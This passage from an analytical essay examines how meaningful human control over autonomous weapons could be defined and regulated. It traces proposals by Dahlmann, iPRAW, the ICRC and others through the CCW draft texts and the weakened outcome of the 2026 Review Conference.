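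The US also concentrates on the effects of strikes. CNA (2018), an American research centre, recommended that the CCW talks focus on outcomes instead of processes such as human control. Under a test based on outcomes, an unsupervised weapon would be preferable to a supervised one if it harmed fewer civilians. Dahlmann and Dickow could not accept that, because they think a human must make the legal decision either way.

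Evidence could narrow this dispute but not end it. In 2019 iPRAW asked states for examples in which autonomy had made selecting targets more precise, not just hitting them. Good examples would strengthen the American case considerably, but they would not resolve the objection to letting a machine choose whom to kill, even if it chooses well.

| | What people control | When and how | Banned whatever the context |
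|---|---|---|---|
| iPRAW and the SWP papers | The use of force | By design and in use, through understanding and the option to intervene | No separate class of target; only weapons without sufficient control |
| ICRC | The effects of an attack | Assessment before activation, strict limits, then supervision | Unpredictable AWS; AWS that target people |
| Roff and Moyes | Each attack | Before, during and after use, with a human judgement for every attack | Not specified in their 2016 briefing |
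| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Selection and engagement of targets | Levels 1 and 2 unless states agree on an exception | Level 5 |
| United States | How the commander's intention takes effect | Design that allows "appropriate" judgement | Nothing beyond existing law |

### Weapons that target people

Campaigners now want more than the 2016 briefing asked for. Human Rights Watch (2021) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic proposed a treaty that combines prohibitions with regulations, under a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and weapons that by their nature work without such control. States would have to ensure that the remaining AWS could be used only with meaningful control. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that includes Article 36, proposed a similar framework.

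The general duty is nearly the same as the one Dahlmann and colleagues recommend, and the first prohibition follows from it. The ban on targeting people goes beyond their recommendation, because it would make such a weapon illegal even if it were supervised.

Article 36 developed a way of drawing this line in *Target profiles* (2019). Minor (2020), in *‘Autonomous’ Weapons*, applies it to all weapons that, once activated, match sensor readings to a "target profile", such as a certain shape or heat pattern. This covers simple mines as well as advanced drones and does not require a definition of autonomy. A treaty could then allow profiles of tanks and forbid profiles of people. Dahlmann's case against technical definitions is much weaker against this approach, which describes a process rather than a type of machine.

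Some reasons for the ban are practical. The ICRC points out that a person's legal protection can change quickly before a strike. Human Rights Watch adds that recognising surrender may depend on tone of voice, facial expression or local culture, and that biased data could cause a weapon to wrongly attack some groups. Better machines might overcome these objections, at least in part.

On dignity, however, Dahlmann and Dickow argued in 2019 that a machine reduces the person it selects to a data point and that "even technical improvements cannot solve this problem". If so, it is hard to see how a favourable context could solve it, because software that selects a soldier in an empty desert reduces him to a data point as much as it would in a crowded town. This argument seems to lead directly to the ban that campaigners want.

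Yet the 2021 paper proposes no such ban. For a weapon that keeps combatants from crossing a border, it calls only for closer monitoring. The paper was published in April 2021, a month before the ICRC announced its position, so it was not a reply to the ICRC.

One could reconcile the two papers by reading the duty of control as very strict whenever the targets are people. A human would then have to choose each person to be attacked. Since the weapon would no longer select targets by itself, the duty would amount to a ban on anti-personnel AWS. Boulanin and colleagues come close to this view. They expect such weapons to need closer human involvement in all circumstances, possibly full remote control, because fences and time limits don't protect a soldier who surrenders.

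The alternative is to treat dignity as a matter of degree. The 2021 paper tends toward this view when it considers whether *too much* automation in target selection violates dignity. A guard who watches the border and can stop the gun might then be enough. But this gives up much of the 2019 claim, because the software still selects the person and the guard merely doesn't object.

The strict reading fits the dignity argument better. Armies would also have given up little by following it in 2020, at least with sentry guns, which according to Boulanin and colleagues left the decision to fire to a human once they had detected a target. Armies may now have more to give up, since the ICRC reports that militaries are widening the range of targets and situations for autonomous weapons.

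Landmines are a precedent for a ban. States first restricted their use and required precautions, then later prohibited anti-personnel mines. The ICRC regards mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons and cites this history in its case for new law. The parallel is imperfect because a border gun, unlike a mine, could have a supervisor, but states did give up on context-dependent rules for a weapon that its victims set off.

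However, the ban has its own difficulty with dignity. The BONUS shell searches for vehicles and can kill the people inside them, and iPRAW's counterattack weapon fires at a launcher and may kill its crew. Neither clearly "targets people" in the ICRC's sense, though in both cases a machine selects an object whose destruction may kill people. A defender of the ban can reply that software is less likely to confuse a tank with something civilian than a soldier with a farmer. This is a good argument about distinction, but it does not explain why armour should matter to dignity.

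### Is "meaningful" too vague?

In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* (2026), an opinion piece for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Holland Michel blames the word "meaningful" for much of the deadlock in the CCW. Some people take it to mean a hand on the trigger, while others would count an engineer who wrote part of the targeting software years earlier. He also finds the concept too passive, since an operator can have a kill switch and never touch it.

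His second complaint is stronger and applies to iPRAW's option to intervene. He would replace "meaningful" with "mindful", which would require the operator to be present, attentive and aware of their own biases. An interface might, for example, make the operator check other sources for civilians before approving an attack. These ideas are useful for training and design. But as a legal term, "mindful" looks no more precise than "meaningful", and it is unclear how it would apply to a missile defence system that has to fire within seconds.

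The adjective also probably did not cause the deadlock. Holland Michel himself acknowledges that multilateral dysfunction played a part. According to Human Rights Watch, India, Russia and the United States opposed a new treaty in 2021 by arguing that existing law was sufficient. A better adjective would not have answered that objection.

Roff and Moyes answered the charge of vagueness ten years before he made it, explaining that "meaningful" mainly signals that governments still have to work out what kind of control is necessary. Eklund does some of that work in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for Sweden's defence research agency. He acknowledges that definitions differ but finds common elements, among them control of the context, understanding of the weapon and its environment, predictability, supervision with the ability to intervene, and accountability.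 These elements show that the term has content, but not how much of each a given weapon needs.

The rival terms are hardly more precise. "Appropriate" judgement raises the same question of degree. When the ICRC announced its position, the American analyst Paul Scharre predicted in Defense One (2021) that the debate would turn to what counts as an "unpredictable" weapon. The ban on targeting people is the clearest of these rules, despite the problem of crews, because it depends on what the weapon is meant to target rather than on how much control is enough.

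In response to the objection that human control is too vague a concept, Dahlmann and colleagues propose putting a general duty of human control in a treaty and explaining what it means in different contexts in collections of best practice or other non-binding documents. Vagueness alone does not disqualify a legal duty, since international humanitarian law already uses open terms. For example, the proportionality rule forbids "excessive" civilian harm without giving a number.

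The non-binding part of the reply is weaker than the rest. Russia accepts human control in principle but wants each state to work out the details for itself, and non-binding guidance would nearly allow that. Amoroso and Tamburrini would put the strict default and the duty to regulate exceptions into the treaty itself. This would be harder to negotiate, but a state could no longer simply declare its own level of control sufficient.

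## What rule would follow, and could states agree on it?

Dahlmann and her co-authors would put their general duty of human control into a new protocol to the CCW, a framework treaty that already has five protocols on particular weapons. They would leave the details to non-binding documents. A weapon without sufficient human control would then be illegal even though the protocol does not name it.

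Arms-control treaties usually limit an object, by banning it or by capping its number or range. This protocol would instead regulate how armed forces decide to use force. Dahlmann and colleagues consider that a new approach, even though humanitarian disarmament has often looked at how people use a weapon. A state that joins a ban on cluster munitions can comply by destroying its stocks. Under a duty of control, a state would have to comply afresh in every operation, because a drone that was lawful to use in the morning could become unlawful later that day if its operator then had ten of them to watch.

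### Checking compliance and controlling exports

An inspector can count missiles but cannot see from the outside how much human control a weapon's software allows. Software is also easy to alter, as iPRAW points out in its 2020 paper on export controls. Even full access to the code would show only what the operator can do. Logs of what the operator saw and approved would be better evidence, but only the armed force that used the weapon would have them.

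Sales add to the problem, since a seller cannot guarantee how much control the buyer will exercise. iPRAW feared that the spread of these weapons could erode a treaty that left each state to implement and verify the rules by itself, and called this a blind spot in the CCW talks. The panel examined four export-control regimes, including the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Members of each regime agree on lists of restricted technology and write them into national law. iPRAW came to three findings:

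1. Export controls can complement arms control but not replace it. Whether states need new ones depends on which rules on human control exist and how well they work.
2. The current regimes do not cover autonomous weapons sufficiently, and lists alone will not close the gap.
3. States could extend the regimes to more of the enabling technology, and make human control a criterion when officials assess risks and grant licences.

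Export control lists are hard to apply to autonomous weapons because they describe items by weight, speed, range or payload. The sensors and processors in an autonomous drone have many other uses, and much machine-learning software is open source. iPRAW considered using function as the criterion, meaning the selection and engagement of targets without human control, but found it difficult to define and verify. This is the problem that led Dahlmann away from technical definitions, and export controls cannot avoid it because a control list, unlike a duty of human control, has to define what it covers.

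The third finding offers a partial way around this. Export officials already consider the risk that a buyer will violate humanitarian law, and they could also ask how the buyer trains and supervises its operators. But the answers would only be promises, and iPRAW notes that officials would have no agreed standard of control to measure them against. The panel also raised the idea of open-source licences that would require users to document what they do with targeting-related software and to ensure human oversight. An army that ignores the laws of war would probably ignore a software licence too, and the panel admitted that this approach would be "quite challenging".

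### Germany's three options

In 2021 Dahlmann and colleagues expected the United States, other NATO members, Russia and probably China to reject binding rules. The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of them could stop a protocol. They saw three options for Germany:

- promote a binding agreement outside the CCW, without these states;
- accept the deadlock and do without international rules;
- keep the Geneva process alive with softer steps, such as non-binding documents and more detailed versions of the eleven guiding principles.

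They rejected the second option because the EU and NATO need a common concept of human control in any case. The first would give up the chance to restrain an arms race among the major powers at least a little. That left the softer steps, which suited Germany's usual role as a mediator and might draw the United States, Russia and China into concessions. The authors say little about the drawbacks of this approach. Germany would have no binding rule for the time being, and progress towards one would depend on the states least willing to accept it.

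Dahlmann and colleagues also wanted Germany to act at home. The parliamentary groups that opposed a ban in the Bundestag had objected to the lack of a definition, but had also been reluctant to restrict technology too early. Dahlmann and colleagues thought a duty of human control could win more support, because a cross-party consensus seemed to be forming around it. Such a duty is probably easier to support partly because it leaves more open. The hardest question, which they raised themselves, is what would happen to Germany's defence if an attacker accepted more automation and fought at machine speed. They answered only that legal and ethical limits, and the possibilities of arms control, would still have to count.

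Two European projects needed an answer sooner. Germany, France and Spain were jointly developing the Future Combat Air System but had not agreed on limits for its autonomous functions. The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research and development, had provisional rules against funding weapons that undermine human control, but no criteria for checking whether a project broke them.

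EU Regulation 2021/697, adopted for the fund in April 2021, is narrower than that description. It denies funding to lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over selection and engagement decisions, but only for strikes against humans, and it still allows funding for countermeasures and early-warning systems. A weapon that targets tanks can therefore be funded. The regulation also requires only that such control be possible, so nobody has to use it.

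### The Geneva draft

In 2023 the CCW states told the GGE to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". This was close to the softer course Dahlmann and colleagues had favoured, because delegations could work on the content without committing to a treaty. The Dutch chair collected the results in a "rolling text". In September 2025, 42 states called it a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 supported that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

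The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) has much in common with what Dahlmann and iPRAW had proposed. By then these ideas were widespread among researchers and diplomats, so the resemblance is not evidence of her influence.

| | Dahlmann and iPRAW | Draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Those that need no further human intervention to select and engage targets | Those that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in these tasks |
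| Central duty | A binding duty of human control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure lawful use |
| Operational context | Target, time frame and surroundings determine how closely people must supervise | Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements |
| Understanding | An operator follows the situation throughout the attack | Testing, training and understandable interfaces |
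| Intervention | A person can change the decision before the weapon engages | Timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction or a similar mechanism |
| Control by design | Engineers provide for both elements of control | Human judgement and control across the weapon's life cycle |
| Details | In non-binding documents | In the text itself, mostly as things states "should" do |

Dahlmann's concept and the draft are closest on context and differ most on intervention. Because of the "and/or" in the draft's clause, a munition with no radio link would satisfy it by destroying itself after twenty minutes, although nobody could call it off if its targets surrendered in the third minute. The draft also covers understanding less fully. It calls for states to prepare operators well, but does not expressly require anyone to watch the target area during the attack.

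Elsewhere the draft is more specific than the SWP paper. It prohibits the use of a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. It calls on states to ensure that the system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, and to mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". It requires states to investigate possible violations through their own mechanisms but provides for no outside verification, the weakness iPRAW had feared.

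Something like the proposed collections of best practice is also being developed. UNIDIR's *Field manual multi-domain scenario catalogue* (2026) describes realistic uses of autonomous weapons in the air, on land and at sea, with questions about humanitarian law for each. A commander could use it to identify which questions to ask. But the catalogue is neutral and does not specify how much control is enough, which Dahlmann and colleagues had left to the non-binding documents.

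### What the September report left out

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), calls it a significant diplomatic breakthrough. The delegations paid for it with several safeguards. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21, compares the report with the chair's draft of June and finds that these provisions had gone:

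- the ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit;
- the requirement that a weapon's operation be sufficiently predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable;
- the rule against substantial changes to targets or mission parameters without a human's action or approval;
- the limit on how many engagements a weapon may carry out by itself;
- the review of later modifications that affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets;
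- the commitment not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody can use lawfully.

Only weeks earlier, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had listed the first two among the elements that states must retain. It had also repeated the ICRC's call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, a ban that the draft lacked.

Israel objected to the first provision, arguing that humanitarian law requires only a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the available information, and does not make foreseeing a weapon's effects a condition of lawful use. The United States considered the provision redundant because another clause already required lawful use. Austria replied that the wording had long been in the draft without objection and only reflected existing law. The wording supports Austria against Israel, because foresight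 was needed only "as required by IHL". The American objection is therefore stronger than Israel's, but redundancy is a weak reason to delete a safeguard. The loss is serious for Dahlmann and her co-authors, because their argument about commanders' responsibility depends on effects being foreseeable.

The loss of the review clause matters because states often change weapons through software updates, and the clause would have called for them to check whether a weapon could still be used lawfully after an update.

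Delegations also argued over word order. The June draft used the phrase "human judgement and control", while others wanted "control and human judgement". Portugal, Pakistan and their allies objected that the second version would allow a machine to exercise the control. 한겨레21 lists "human control" among the things that the United States and others removed. Most of Dahlmann's concept depends on the word "human". Pakistan had explained the original phrase a year earlier in terms close to iPRAW's. Judgement meant the legal assessment of the target and the likely harm to civilians, and control meant the ability to act on that assessment by starting, changing or stopping the attack.

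The definition was also disputed. The report defines an autonomous weapon as weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. Sari points out that in a network of sensors, analytical software and weapons, the parts that work together may change from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to say in advance which parts belong to the weapon. Dahlmann and her co-authors had expected definitions to fail for distributed systems like this. The chair, however, thought the new wording meant the same as the old.

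Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless treats the report as a sufficient basis for negotiations. The CCW's Review Conference in November was to decide whether to begin them.

### The Review Conference and the way out of Geneva

A clear majority at the conference initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold favours a treaty and blames both powers, but his account of the drafts is detailed. By Friday the protocol had become a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone could explain, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". Under the text at about two on Saturday morning, 21 November, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions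 and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. An hour and a half later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the 128 countries will therefore keep talking until 2028 about an instrument whose legal status remains open. In 2021, Dahlmann and colleagues judged a protocol unlikely, and so far they have been right. Their hope for the softer course has been only partly met. It kept Russia and the United States in the talks, but most of the concessions came from the states that wanted a treaty.

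This makes the option they rejected, an agreement outside the CCW, look better. Such an agreement would give up the chance of restraining the major powers, but after November that chance is smaller than it seemed in 2021. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) calls for taking the issue elsewhere, and Løvold draws the same conclusion. The UN General Assembly is one possible venue, since it decides by vote. In December 2024 it passed Resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, calling for informal consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in 2025. Consultations are much less than a treaty, and many of the 166 states might hesitate to sign one that their most powerful allies or rivals had refused.

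States that did sign could restore the deleted safeguards and write the duty of human control as they wished. Germany would then face the difficulty within NATO. Dahlmann and colleagues warned in 2021 of conflict if, in a joint mission, American forces ran highly automated operations that Germany considered legally and ethically problematic. With a treaty in force, German officers in that mission would have to follow a rule that did not apply to the Americans.
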